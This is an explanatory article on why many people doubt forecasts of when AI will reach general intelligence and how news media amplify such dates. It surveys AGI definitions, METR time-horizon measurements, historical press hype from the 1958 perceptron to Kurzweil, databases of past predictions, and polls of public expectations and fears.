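# Public scepticism about AI timelines and how the news media amplify predictions

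## What an AI timeline says and why people doubt it

An AI timeline is a forecast of when artificial intelligence will reach a stated level of ability or have a stated effect on the world. Company executives, academic researchers, tournament forecasters and scenario writers all produce them. Most people see these forecasts only in the news, usually as a single year, and many do not believe them.

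This disagreement has practical consequences because forecasts affect AI's development. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) point out that optimistic forecasts draw money and talent into AI and may speed up its development, while pessimistic ones may slow it down. Language models largely drafted their review for the research organisation RAND, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, and people checked it.

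### The milestone behind the date

The milestone in most headlines is artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly any intellectual task a person can. Definitions vary, and the forecast date varies with them. The oldest definition in METR's *AGI*, a briefing from a nonprofit that tests AI models, dates from 1997 and requires systems that "rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed". OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, defined AGI in its 2018 charter as autonomous systems that outperform people "at most economically valuable work". Researchers at Google DeepMind sorted AGI into five levels in 2023, with ChatGPT already at the lowest. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, proposed economic growth of 10% a year as the test. Early users of the term meant a machine that could think and also make coffee or fix a car, but robotics lagged behind computing and,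 according to Science News' *As AI advances, the meaning of artificial general intelligence remains murky*, most of the field settled for a narrower definition.

By some definitions, AGI is already here. *Pathways to AGI* (2026) cites Daniela Amodei, president of the AI company Anthropic, who suggested that some commercial models have reached a kind of AGI. Her evidence was that Anthropic's model Claude writes code about as well as the company's top engineers. A reader who sees "AGI by 2030" in one newspaper and "AGI has arrived" in another may be seeing two definitions of AGI rather than a disagreement about the facts. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) describes a similar dispute from 2023, when a research team reported "sparks" of AGI in an early frontier model. The two sides largely agreed about what the model had done but disagreed about whether it counted as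 AGI.

Small changes in the wording of a question can move the predicted date by decades. In a 2023 survey, AI researchers' central estimate was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task, but 2116 for the full automation of labour, which sounds like nearly the same milestone.

Superintelligence goes beyond AGI. It is AI far more capable than the best people at nearly every intellectual task. Transformative AI is AI that changes the economy or society on the scale of the Industrial Revolution. Recursive self-improvement happens when AI does the research that produces more capable AI, which then does further research. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, divides this process into three steps. A more capable model supplies more research labour, the labour adds to the total research effort, and the effort yields a more capable model. The loop can weaken at any step. For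 example, extra labour may achieve little if there is not enough computing power to run the experiments. AI could therefore take over all AI research without setting off runaway progress, and Davidson treats these as separate forecasts.

News stories often treat such claims as one. The philosopher Dan Williams (2026) separates them in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, where he describes a community that expects self-improvement within a few years, superintelligence quickly after that, and a transformed world very shortly afterwards. Someone could accept the start of that sequence and reject the end. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, lists six events a timeline might predict, from the first system with some particular ability to the death of every human. He adds that even self-improvement does not happen at a single moment.

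Sarma and colleagues offer a simpler way to sort predictions, which helps with most headlines. An ability first exists, probably inside the company that built it. Later, people use it widely, and later still, it affects productivity or jobs. So a computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on work until 2045 can both be right.

### One forecast, two honest dates

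Even with the milestone fixed, a careful forecaster spreads probability over many years rather than predicting a single one. The numbers below are invented.

| Year in which AGI arrives | Chance | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 10% | 10% |
| 2027 | 20% | 30% |
| 2028 | 15% | 45% |
| 2029 | 10% | 55% |
| Later, thinly spread | 45% | 100% |

The modal forecast, the single most likely year for AGI, is 2027. The median forecast is 2029, the year when the cumulative probability passes 50%. A journalist could accurately report either year. It would be equally accurate, but much less interesting to readers, to report that the same forecaster gives a 70% chance that AGI will not arrive by the end of 2027.

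The spread also means that a forecaster's date can move later without any change in their view of how AI develops, which readers rarely hear. Suppose 2027 ends without AGI and the forecaster has learned nothing else. The 30% on the first two years is gone, and the remaining 70% has to be scaled up to 100%. The chance of AGI by the end of 2029 is now 25 out of 70, or about 36%, so the median has moved past 2029.

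Forecasts with a narrower target can be scored sooner, and METR maintains a popular one. It times skilled people on tasks, mostly in software, and gives AI models the same tasks. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the measure it uses, called the time horizon. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, at which it succeeds at a given rate, usually half the time. A two-hour horizon describes how hard a task the model can manage. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that it does not mean the model works alone for two hours or can do any two-hour job.

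In January 2026 the forecaster Ajeya Cotra gave a median prediction of 24 hours for the longest horizon at the end of the year, with a one-in-five chance of less than about 15 hours and a one-in-five chance of more than about 40 (Cotra, 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). By early March, with ten months of the year left, a new Claude model had reached roughly 12 hours, and Cotra judged the forecast much too conservative. The measurement was uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR had few tasks long enough to test the model properly.

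### Who makes the forecasts

Company leaders see unreleased systems before anyone else, but they also sell them. Researchers, who give their dates mostly in surveys, know the field but usually have no record as forecasters. Superforecasters have made unusually accurate forecasts in scored tournaments, though they may know little about AI. Scenario writers describe a future as a dated story, of which *AI 2027* is the best known. Futurists extend long trends across decades in books and talks.

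The superforecasters' record does not settle whom to trust on AI timelines. Williams recalls that in a 2022 tournament they gave a 2.3% chance that an AI system would reach a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. One did so in July 2025. A single miss proves little about probabilistic forecasting, but it is a reason not to assume that skill on ordinary questions carries over to AI timelines. Sarma and colleagues find no empirical basis for deciding how much weight to give forecasting skill relative to knowledge of AI. They put more trust in the shift towards earlier dates across surveys, prediction markets and models than in any particular year.

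### Five grounds for doubt

Two people who both say "I don't believe it" about a date may have quite different reasons.

- Earlier predictions failed. An analysis of 95 of them, which Sarma and colleagues cite, found that experts' forecasts looked just like those of non-experts and like past failures.
- The speaker gains from the claim. In CJR's *Q&A* (2025), an interview in the Columbia Journalism Review, the technology critic Max Read argued that talk of imminent AGI helps companies raise money.
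- The method or the definition is weak. Alison Gopnik, a psychologist, says in Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?* that there is no such thing as general intelligence, while Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, calculates that estimates built on METR's chart run to 33 times the task length OpenAI reports from its own internal work.
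- Ability will take long to change daily life. American manufacturing waited two to four decades after it began adopting electricity for productivity gains across the sector.
- Present harms matter more. The computer scientist Ben Recht told Science News that a focus on imminent AGI could obscure what AI is already doing to society.

A run of failed predictions justifies low starting odds, which later evidence can raise. A motive to exaggerate is better evidence about the speaker than about the claim. In *主張：「超知能」近づく？ AI企業の誇大宣伝にだまされるな*, an article for the Japanese edition of MIT Technology Review, Gebru and Bender accuse AI companies of hype and the media of spreading it, and they argue that recent AI results in mathematics were less novel than they looked. In November 2026 a mathematician at Anthropic, working with Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem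 in mathematics. Anthropic had strong commercial reasons to announce the proof, and independent checkers confirmed it.

Bender (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, argues that even "artificial intelligence" has never referred to a coherent set of technologies and that it began as a marketing term in a 1955 grant proposal. If so, "AGI by 2030" is too vague to be right or wrong. That is a fair complaint about many headlines, but it applies much less to a forecast that names a test anyone can check, such as the Olympiad medal.

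People who expect slow effects may still accept an early date, believing that some laboratory will have AGI in 2027 but that most offices will look much the same in 2035. The usual reply is that software spreads faster than electric motors did, since ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months. But signing up for a chatbot is a much smaller step than reorganising a factory, and Sarma and colleagues describe the evidence so far as mixed. People who put present harms first need not have an opinion about the date; they object to how much attention it gets. Williams, who is sympathetic to the sceptics, thinks their best arguments count against the speed and scale of the predicted change but not against its direction.

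People can also doubt a timeline and still worry about AI. Mowshowitz puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at under 50% and thinks some people are overreacting to recent evidence, but he is still alarmed enough to want slower AI development. Read describes illustrators and writers who oppose AI because it threatens their living, and people who oppose it for that reason must think it works. A poll that finds most people worried about AI therefore does not measure how many of them believe a particular predicted date.

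### From forecast to headline

A forecast usually becomes news when a source supplies a number and an editor puts it in a headline. Other outlets then repeat it, often without checking the source.

In March 2025 the New York Times columnist Ezra Klein published a conversation with Ben Buchanan, who had advised the Biden administration on AI. Klein said that "person after person" from AI laboratories and government had been telling him it was about to happen, within two to three years. Soon afterwards Kevin Roose, a technology columnist at the same paper, warned that most people were underestimating AI, and Joshua Rothman of The New Yorker made a similar argument. Readers might treat the three articles as separate confirmations, but Klein's, at least, relied on what insiders had told him. Read complained that journalists had adopted the industry's term without defining it in a measurable way.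 The period Klein's sources gave runs from about March 2027 to March 2028, so nobody can yet judge whether they were right.

Measurements spread through the news in the same way. On 20 November 2026, METR published its latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds that those capabilities "are getting harder to measure". MIT Technology Review covered it, and the same day a smaller site, Newsroom America, retold that coverage in *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Two days later, Faisal (2026) gave a figure of about one working week in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, on the site Paktechstan, and credited it to another outlet, The Information.

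A working week is close to the top of the range Cotra had given in January, so the number was newsworthy. Faisal's headline leaves out the success rate and the kind of work, though it does warn that AI "still fails the judgment test", and Newsroom America reports that METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. Both articles conveyed the caveat about judgment more accurately than the numbers. They give the original chart a doubling time of about four months, perhaps because they share a source. The original figure was about seven months, for models from 2019 to 2025; the doubling time since 2024 is three to four months.

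## Press reports of thinking machines, 1958 to 2011

### The Navy's perceptron

Newspapers were printing predictions about thinking machines long before anyone spoke of AGI. In July 1958 the US Navy invited reporters in Washington to see the perceptron, a learning machine that the Cornell psychologist Frank Rosenblatt had designed with Navy money. Rosenblatt had not yet built the machine, so the reporters watched a program running on a Weather Bureau computer. The program read cards with squares marked on the left or the right, and after fifty trials it began to label them correctly.

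A perceptron passes input signals through connections of adjustable strength and adds up the results. It gives one answer if the total is above a threshold and the other if not. Training changes the connection strengths, so nobody has to write a rule for telling left from right.

The New York Times reported on 8 July 1958 that the Navy expected the perceptron to "walk, talk, see, write, reproduce itself and be conscious of its existence". The Navy expected a first version that could read and write to take about a year and cost $100,000, and later ones to recognise people, call out their names and translate speech instantly. On 13 July the paper ran a second story, "Electronic 'Brain' Teaches Itself". Smithsonian magazine's *In the Early Days of Machine Learning, Massive Computers Said George Harrison* mentions that story in its account of the Mark I, a room-sized perceptron with 400 light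 sensors. A Tulsa newspaper ran the headline "Frankenstein Monster Designed by Navy Robot That Thinks".

Other scientists reacted badly. In his book on the perceptron, Rosenblatt (1962) blamed this partly on his own early reports, which lacked mathematical rigour, and partly on the press, which he compared to "a pack of happy bloodhounds". This is a little unfair to the reporters, because the Times got its list of future abilities from the Navy, and Rosenblatt himself had told the paper that the perceptron would be the first device to think as the human brain does. In its description of *Perceptron*, a history of the machine, the publisher punctum books blames the funders, the press and the inventor for overselling the machine.

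In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert of MIT proved that simple networks of this kind could not do certain things, and money for neural network research soon became scarce. Yet much of the Navy's list has come true. Neural networks, which descend from the perceptron, now recognise faces, translate speech and write. Nobody has shown that one is conscious. The Navy gave no date for most of these abilities, but few readers who saw "about a year" given for the first can have expected the rest to take half a century.

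### Ten years to a chess champion

Some researchers did give dates. Herbert Simon, who wrote some of the first AI programs with Allen Newell, said in a 1957 talk that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion and would compose music that critics valued. A computer first beat the reigning champion in a match in 1997, thirty years after Simon's deadline.

Simon's best-known prediction, from 1960, is that within twenty years machines would be capable of "doing any work that a man can do". Muehlhauser (2016), who traced many early forecasts to their sources for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy Project, thinks people exaggerate this one. In the same passage, Simon expected people to keep the jobs in which machines had the smallest advantage, such as manual work in rough surroundings or dealing with customers face to face. This softens his forecast about employment, but he still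 said that machines would be technically able to do all human work by 1980, and they were not.

The British mathematician I. J. Good repeatedly revised his forecast for machine intelligence. In 1959 he guessed that a useful artificial brain would take twenty years to build, give or take a factor of one and a half. In 1962 he predicted an "explosion" in 1978, when machines would design better machines, an early version of the idea of recursive self-improvement. By 1970 he expected an "ultraintelligent machine" in about 1994, plus or minus ten years.

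### Life magazine meets Shakey

In November 1970, the contents page of Life advertised the "fearsome reality of a machine with a mind of its own" (Life, 1970). The machine was Shakey, a wheeled robot at the Stanford Research Institute (SRI). Darrach (1970), in *Shaky, the first electronic person*, described it rolling down a corridor, finding a block on a platform, pushing a ramp into place and driving up to knock the block off. He wrote that, with the right equipment, it could explore the Moon for months without a signal from Earth.

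Darrach's article is famous for quoting Minsky as saying that in three to eight years there would be "a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being". According to the quotation, the machine would be able to read Shakespeare, grease a car and play office politics. It would reach genius level within months, and a few months after that its powers would be "incalculable". Darrach checked the prediction with other researchers, many of whom thought the timetable optimistic and suggested 15 years instead.

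Minsky denied having said it. According to the histories that Muehlhauser consulted, he wrote a long rebuttal at the time, and in an interview published in 1997 he called the quotation "made up". He remembered agreeing with his colleague John McCarthy that an intelligent machine might take from four to four hundred years. Bert Raphael, one of Shakey's builders, said that the team had been changing computer systems throughout Darrach's visit and had never demonstrated anything for him. He also said that many of the quotations were imaginary or out of context.

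Darrach was careless. He misspelt the robot's name and called Alan Turing "Ronald". The historian Daniel Crevier says that the supposed Moon explorer could barely manage a straight corridor, though SRI's *Shakey the Robot* describes it as able to plan, find routes and rearrange simple objects. Minsky's memory may not be reliable either. The earliest source Muehlhauser could find for Minsky's "four to four hundred years" dates from 1981, after the three to eight years had passed, and in 2016 Muehlhauser was still asking whether anyone had a copy of the rebuttal. Darrach's quotation is too doubtful to use as evidence of what Minsky believed in 1970. But nobody disputes that Minsky wrote in 1967 that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be substantially solved "within a generation", a prediction that also proved wrong.

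Darrach did report that many computer scientists, mostly hardware engineers, dismissed talk of independent machines as "cybernetic hoopla", but he gave readers no idea how common such doubts were. In a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near the field, 27% expected machines with adult human intelligence within 20 years and 42% thought they would take more than 50.

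### Dreyfus and Lighthill

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus made the best-known case against the optimists in a 1965 RAND report, *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*. AI programs of the time followed explicit rules for handling symbols, but Dreyfus argued that people mostly think differently. A good chess player focuses on the promising part of the board without checking every move, and a listener uses context to understand an ambiguous sentence without running through its possible meanings. If that is right, adding rules will not enable even a program that does very well on toy problems to handle ordinary life.

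Muehlhauser expected to find Dreyfus's argument unconvincing but came to think that Dreyfus was largely correct about 1960s methods, and for roughly the right reasons. AI researchers hardly answered Dreyfus at the time, and often misstated his argument when they did. His loose wording made the argument easier to misstate. He would say that a "digital computer" could not do something when he meant a digital computer programmed with rules, and neural networks running on digital computers now handle ambiguous sentences well. He had also remarked that no program could play even amateur chess, and two years later he lost a game to one.

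Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, made the case more carefully. In 1961 he suggested that recognising patterns and translating languages might need a new type of computer in which no single component had a simple function that anyone could describe, which is a fair description of a neural network. He did not expect such a computer soon, and in 1963 he wrote that machines smarter than people were "a long way in the future". John Pierce of Bell Labs replied to Minsky's predictions at the 1961 meeting, "These are nice bets, but how long do we have to wait?"

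The sceptic with the most influence over funding was James Lighthill, a mathematician whom Britain's Science Research Council asked to review AI. His 1973 report found that the field had not had the impact its founders promised. He blamed the combinatorial explosion, the way possibilities multiply as a problem grows. A program that has ten options at each step must consider a million sequences to look six steps ahead and a trillion to look twelve. Methods that worked on a table of toy blocks therefore failed in a real room.

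Lighthill was right about those methods but wrong to expect the field to split into industrial automation and the study of the brain, with little of value in between. The British government used his report to end support for AI at all but two universities. It restored the funding in the 1980s, when "expert systems", programs that applied specialists' rules to one narrow task, had begun to make or save money. By 1986 one such system was saving the computer maker DEC an estimated $40 million a year.

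By the 1980s, AI researchers were warning the press. A 1982 Fortune article opened with the question of whether AI was on the threshold of a breakthrough, but most of it described how hard it was to get even simple programs working. It quoted Patrick Winston of MIT, who feared that "romantic expectations" would again end in disappointment. At a 1984 panel, near the height of the boom, AI researchers coined the term "AI winter" for a collapse of funding and interest. Muehlhauser's impression is that after about 1973 few experts discussed human-level AI as a possibility within the next few decades, and that the 1980s boom was mostly about narrow commercial products.

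### Kurzweil's 2029 and 2045

The inventor Ray Kurzweil's forecasts brought human-level AI back into the news. He plotted how much computing power $1,000 would buy and found that it doubled every couple of years, a pattern he traced back to 1900. Extending the curve, he predicted that scientists would reverse-engineer the human brain by the mid-2020s and that computers would reach human-level intelligence by the end of that decade. He expected the "Singularity" in 2045, when the AI created that year would amount to about a billion times all the human intelligence of 2011.

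Time (2011) put these dates in a cover story by Lev Grossman. Grossman wrote that many people thought the Singularity was nonsense, and he quoted the biologist Dennis Bray, who argued that living cells can take up vastly more states than electronic circuits. But he also called it "a serious hypothesis about the future of life on Earth". The cover line, "2045: The Year Man Becomes Immortal", went well beyond the article, in which 2045 is the date when machine intelligence reaches a certain quantity. Kurzweil hoped that such machines would then defeat ageing, but the article gives no year for that.

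Other outlets mostly repeated the bolder version. Big Think's *Will You Live Forever?* pointed out that the cover ran on every edition worldwide and called it the most mainstream endorsement of the Singularity so far. The Week's *TIME's report on our robotic future* reduced the profile to its five "most extreme predictions". A writer in Reason's *Time Magazine Stumbles Upon The Singularity* was startled to see the cover in an airport and found the article itself "pretty respectful". Thirteen years later, PC Gamer's *Google's AI visionary says we'll expand intelligence a millionfold by 2045* still reported the same two dates, and its headline also promised the resurrection of the dead.

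Kurzweil's AI predictions have been unusually consistent about the date, 2029. His 2005 book gave that year, and when O'Keefe (2013), in *Can we reverse-engineer the brain?*, asked him how long it would take to build a working artificial brain, he answered, "I've consistently said 2029." He has been less consistent about what will happen then, predicting at different times an artificial brain, human-level intelligence, or a computer that passes the Turing test by convincing a questioner that it is human. Language models had passed short versions of that test by 2025.

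His medical forecasts have been less accurate. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), a sceptical book chapter, cites his 2009 claim that technology could return him to a biological age of forty by 2024. Technology could not do this by 2024, and that year he told an audience that diligent people would stop losing life expectancy by 2029.

### A database of old predictions

Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, tried to study predictions more systematically than by collecting individual failures like these. Their database contained 257 predictions about AI since 1950, of which 95 gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each of the 95 to a single year, taking the midpoint where the forecaster gave a range.

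People often joke that AI is always about twenty years away, and the predictions Armstrong and Sotala analysed gave the joke some support. Of the 62 predictions they labelled expert, 21 put human-level AI between 16 and 25 years ahead, as did 13 of the 33 they labelled non-expert. The data did not fit another popular theory, that forecasters expect AI just in time to save them from dying. Only 12 of the 55 predictions they could check fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death. They concluded that expert predictions were indistinguishable from non-expert ones, and that both resembled the 15 predictions that had already failed. They reached a similar verdict in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (2014), written with a third author, and also judged that models do better than expert judgement.

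The comparison between experts and others was a mistake. In 2016 AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?* pointed out that the public spreadsheet had no column for expertise. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently misread a column that recorded how each person reached the prediction, where one possible entry was "expert authority". Kurzweil, Good and three others were therefore in both groups. Darrach, the *Life* journalist, was among the "experts". Armstrong and Sotala agreed that there had been an error, but the 2026 RAND review still cites the original finding.

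Armstrong then sorted the forecasters by what they actually did. The table shows how far ahead each group's predictions fell.

| Group | 10 to 25 years ahead | More than 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers working on AGI | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Everyone else | 13% | 50% |

These percentages are based on small numbers, but the groups plainly differ. Knowledge of the field could explain the difference, but so could self-selection, since people who expect AGI soon are more likely to choose to work on it.

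AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* describes a cleaned version of the dataset with 65 predictions, excluding duplicates and survey averages. Among predictions made since 2000, the median predicted date was 2033 for AGI researchers and 2051 for other AI researchers. AI Impacts also found that surveys of similar people gave dates roughly a decade later than these public statements. The comparison is rough, but it fits the contrast between Life's interviews and the 1972 survey. People who volunteer a date in public tend to give an early one, so a newspaper that collects such statements will make the field look more optimistic than it is.

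### "They have always been wrong"

The sceptic Michael Shermer gave the popular form of the argument from past failure in *In the Year 9595* (2012), where he predicted of the Singularity that "we are 10 years away ... and always will be". The anonymous website Boys Who Cried AI lists expired forecasts, including the novelist Vernor Vinge's 1993 claim that the means to create superhuman intelligence would exist within thirty years.

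Failed forecasts cannot show whether AGI will arrive in 2030 or 2130, because in either case every forecast for a year before 2026 has failed. Anything that people start predicting early will collect many failed predictions before it happens. Computer chess had collected several by 1996. Simon's ten years had run out in 1967, and Darrach's claim that a chess program would probably "master the masters" in four or five years had failed by 1975. Someone who concluded from those failures that no computer would beat the champion would have been wrong in 1997.

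Armstrong and Sotala's comparison of failed predictions with all predictions has a subtler problem, which is that failed predictions are mostly short-term. A forecast made in 1990 for 2000 has had time to fail, but one made then for 2090 has not. AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* shows that if the failures nevertheless look like the whole collection, the recent predictions must differ from the old ones, which is close to the opposite of what Armstrong and Sotala inferred.

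A forecaster can keep predicting AGI in twenty years without acting in bad faith. Someone who thinks AGI has a 3% chance of arriving in any given year, and learns nothing new, will always give a median date about 23 years ahead. But a date that keeps receding does suggest that the forecaster is not learning much. AI Impacts found that predictions made before and after 2000 looked about equally far ahead, and treats this as weak evidence that forecasters were not responding to events.

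The failed predictions are a good reason to discount a forecaster's confidence. Simon and Minsky were among the most accomplished people in their field, but their sense that success was near was a poor guide. They were extrapolating from programs that worked on tiny problems. Shakey understood about 100 words of English. A forecast made in 2026 deserves the same suspicion if it rests on an insider's feeling that success is near, even if the insider has said so many times, as Elon Musk has. Measurements of what current systems can do are a different kind of evidence, and the failures of the 1960s are little reason to discount them.

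Armstrong and Sotala make a related objection to Kurzweil's method. They argue that steady effort is fairly predictable but new ideas are not, so a curve of computing power gives a date for AI only if AI needs no new ideas. They gave the Riemann hypothesis, then unproved, as an example of a problem whose solution nobody could date. AI could still arrive soon, even if nobody can predict when.

Doubters have also been wrong. The journalist Dylan Matthews knew several people who staked their careers on AI becoming enormously important, and he thought they were making a bad bet. In *The AI people have been right a lot*, he now writes that the bet turned out better than he could have imagined. But they bet on AI's importance, and being right about that does not make any particular predicted year for AGI more accurate.

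Kurzweil's prediction of 2029 was early when Time printed it, about two decades before the median for most AI researchers in the cleaned database. It is no longer unusual. Ezra Klein's insiders expected AGI by early 2028, while the central estimate in the 2023 survey of researchers was 2047. The predicted date has not receded in the way Shermer joked about, since 2029 was 24 years away in 2005 and is about three years away now. Part of Kurzweil's reasoning has already failed, because nobody has reverse-engineered the human brain. But the growth in computing power he relied on did continue, and neural networks needed it.

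## What the public expects and fears

Pollsters often ask people whether AI worries them, but seldom ask when they expect it to reach a particular level of ability. How worried people are about AI is weak evidence of when they expect these abilities, so the two kinds of survey are best read separately.

### What Swedes expect, and when

The most detailed evidence on when people expect AI to have particular effects comes from *When Will AI Transform Society?* (Fors Connolly, Hjerm and Kalucza, 2025). The three sociologists invited a random sample of 4,046 Swedish adults to take part between June and October 2024, and 1,026 did. Respondents said whether AI would lead to each of six developments and, if so, how soon, with options from less than a year to more than 20 years.

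| Development | Expect it at some point | Expect it within ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Major medical breakthroughs | 82.6% | 57.3% |
| Major increase in unemployment | 40.9% | 27.8% |
| Major improvement in living standards | 40.3% | 20.2% |
| Major deterioration of democracy | 38.7% | 27.8% |
| Superintelligent machines beyond human control | 33.9% | 9.5% |
| Machines that do all types of jobs as well as people | 28.4% | 13.1% |

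Fors Connolly and colleagues call the last of these AGI, but their wording is more demanding than most definitions of the term, because "all types of jobs" includes plumbing and nursing. They acknowledge that this wording may have made their respondents more sceptical. It is close to the "full automation of labour" wording that led AI researchers to give 2116 as their central estimate.

More Swedes expected uncontrollable superintelligence than expected machines that could do every job. This would puzzle a forecaster who expects superintelligence to come after AGI. Respondents may have imagined a highly intelligent computer that cannot do manual work such as plumbing, or they may have answered each question without considering the others.

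The paper's abstract says that respondents placed AGI more than 20 years away, but its figures do not support this. Among those who expected machines to do every job, fewer than one in five chose "more than 20 years". The most common answer was six to ten years, and the median was 11 to 15 years, or roughly 2035 to 2039. More importantly, 72% of respondents said machines would never do every job.

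The researchers also sorted respondents into three classes by their pattern of answers. Optimists (47%) expected the benefits and few of the harms. Ambivalent respondents (42%) expected medical advances but also lost jobs and a weaker democracy. Sceptics (11%) thought AI would have little effect. Only a third of them expected medical advances, 8% expected mass unemployment, and none expected higher living standards.

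Sceptics tended to have less education and to say they knew little about AI. Respondents with higher education had about two and a half times the odds of being optimists rather than sceptics, and those who rated their knowledge of AI as good had nearly three times the odds. Scepticism did not differ significantly by gender, and age had no clear effect.

More than 11% of Swedes doubt AI timelines, and it would be wrong to conclude that the doubters are mostly uninformed. The researchers did not use the question about machines doing every job to sort respondents into groups, and most of the people who answered "never" to it must have been optimists or ambivalent. Among people who expected uncontrollable superintelligence, those who claimed to know more about AI gave slightly later dates.

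### Americans who expected AGI by 2025

A 2023 survey of Americans produced far earlier dates. In the Sentience Institute's nationally representative Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey, the median respondent expected AGI in two years (2025) and both human-level AI and superintelligence in five (2028). AI researchers surveyed the same year gave 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task.

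British respondents were in between. *What does the public think about AI?* (Dupont, Wride and Ali, 2023) reports a March 2023 poll of 2,000 UK adults, who on average expected human-level AGI between 2030 and 2039. That was also earlier than most AI experts expected at the time.

### LEAP and the eight-hour task

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) puts the same questions to AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers, economists, superforecasters and members of the public, and returns to them for new forecasts. In its eighth wave, from 20 April to 11 May 2026, participants were asked when an AI model would succeed 80% of the time on software tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median answer was 2037 for the public, 2030 for the experts and 2028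 for the superforecasters.

The three groups hardly differed about the near future. The public expected AI to manage tasks of up to 3 hours at that success rate by the end of 2026, the experts 3.4 hours and the superforecasters 3.5. A preview of Anthropic's Mythos model reached 3 hours 6 minutes before the survey closed. Going from three hours to eight takes about one and a half doublings, so the public's two medians imply a doubling roughly every seven years. On METR's original chart, which uses a 50% success rate, the doubling time was about seven months. The two medians may not reflect any one person's view, but the public seems to have expected rapid progress to slow very soon.

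The public also forecasts a smaller impact from AI than experts and superforecasters do. LEAP uses a ten-point scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver, on which credit cards are a 7, electricity is an 8 and agriculture is a 9. The public's average forecast for AI's impact by 2040 was 7.25, compared with 7.89 for superforecasters and 8.06 for experts. Over the previous nine months, superforecasters had raised their average by 0.39, experts by 0.20 and the public by 0.07.

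### Why the dates disagree

The public therefore looks less sceptical than the experts about AI timelines in one comparison and more sceptical in another. In 2023, Americans expected human-level AI to arrive almost twenty years earlier than researchers did. In 2026, the members of the public in LEAP gave a date for the eight-hour task that was seven years later than the experts' date.

Definitions probably explain much of this. AIMS respondents saw the terms "AGI", "human-level" and "superintelligence" with no explanation, and many people thought AI was already close to human intelligence. When Dupont and colleagues asked which creature's intelligence was closest to that of the most advanced AI, 27% of respondents chose a human adult and 10% chose a dog. A prediction of AGI within two years would seem modest to someone who sees ChatGPT as close to a human adult.

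LEAP defines AGI much more strictly. The system must be on sale and must outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. If that happened, the median expert expected it in 2050. An American who said 2025 and an expert who said 2050 were therefore forecasting largely different things.

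The form of the question also affects the results. In the Swedish survey, people could say that a development would never happen. The median respondent thinks machines will never do every job if "never" answers are counted, but expects it between 2035 and 2039 if they are excluded.

A softly worded poll question can get a majority to agree where a stricter one gets only a minority. In a 2025 poll reported by Android Central, 64% of Americans thought it somewhat or very likely that AI would be able to perform any intellectual task a human can. That is more than twice the 28% of Swedes who expected machines to do all jobs. But the American question covered only intellectual tasks and included "somewhat likely" as an answer, while the Swedish one allowed only yes or no.

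The samples differ as well. Only a quarter of the invited Swedes replied, and people interested in AI may have been more willing to. AIMS took place in the year after ChatGPT's release, when new models were constantly in the news. LEAP's members of the public, unlike most people, have answered earlier rounds of questions about AI. Nobody can tell from these surveys how much of the gap between Sweden and America is a real difference between the countries.

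LEAP's comparison between the public and experts is the most reliable, because both groups forecast the same event. The Swedish survey is better evidence of whether ordinary people expect these developments at all. The AIMS dates may mostly reflect what people thought the terms meant.

### How afraid Americans are

There is much more evidence about fear, particularly from the autumn of 2026, when the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI had called for slower AI development. Quinnipiac University and CBS News reported their own polls in *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) and *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), respectively. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports Politico's results. Ortutay and Sanders's *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026), written for the Associated Press, covers a poll by AP-NORC,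 the agency's joint research centre with the University of Chicago. 김's *미국인 10명 중 9명 "AI, 기대보다 우려"* (2026) covers CNN's poll for Korean readers.

| Poll | Respondents | Subject of the question | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politico, 13–15 September | 2,064 US adults, online | The risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity | 17% almost certain, 20% significant, 26% moderate |
| CNN, 16–17 September | 1,206 US adults | The possibility that AI will one day surpass human intelligence | 88% concerned, 12% excited |
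| CBS News, published 18 September | Americans | Whether AI models will act on their own to harm people | Most worry that they will |
| Quinnipiac University, published 30 September | US adults | Concern that future AI could potentially threaten human survival | 38% very concerned, 35% somewhat, 14% not so concerned, 11% not at all |
| AP-NORC, published 8 October | US adults | The speed of AI development | 64% too fast, 27% about right, 8% too slow |

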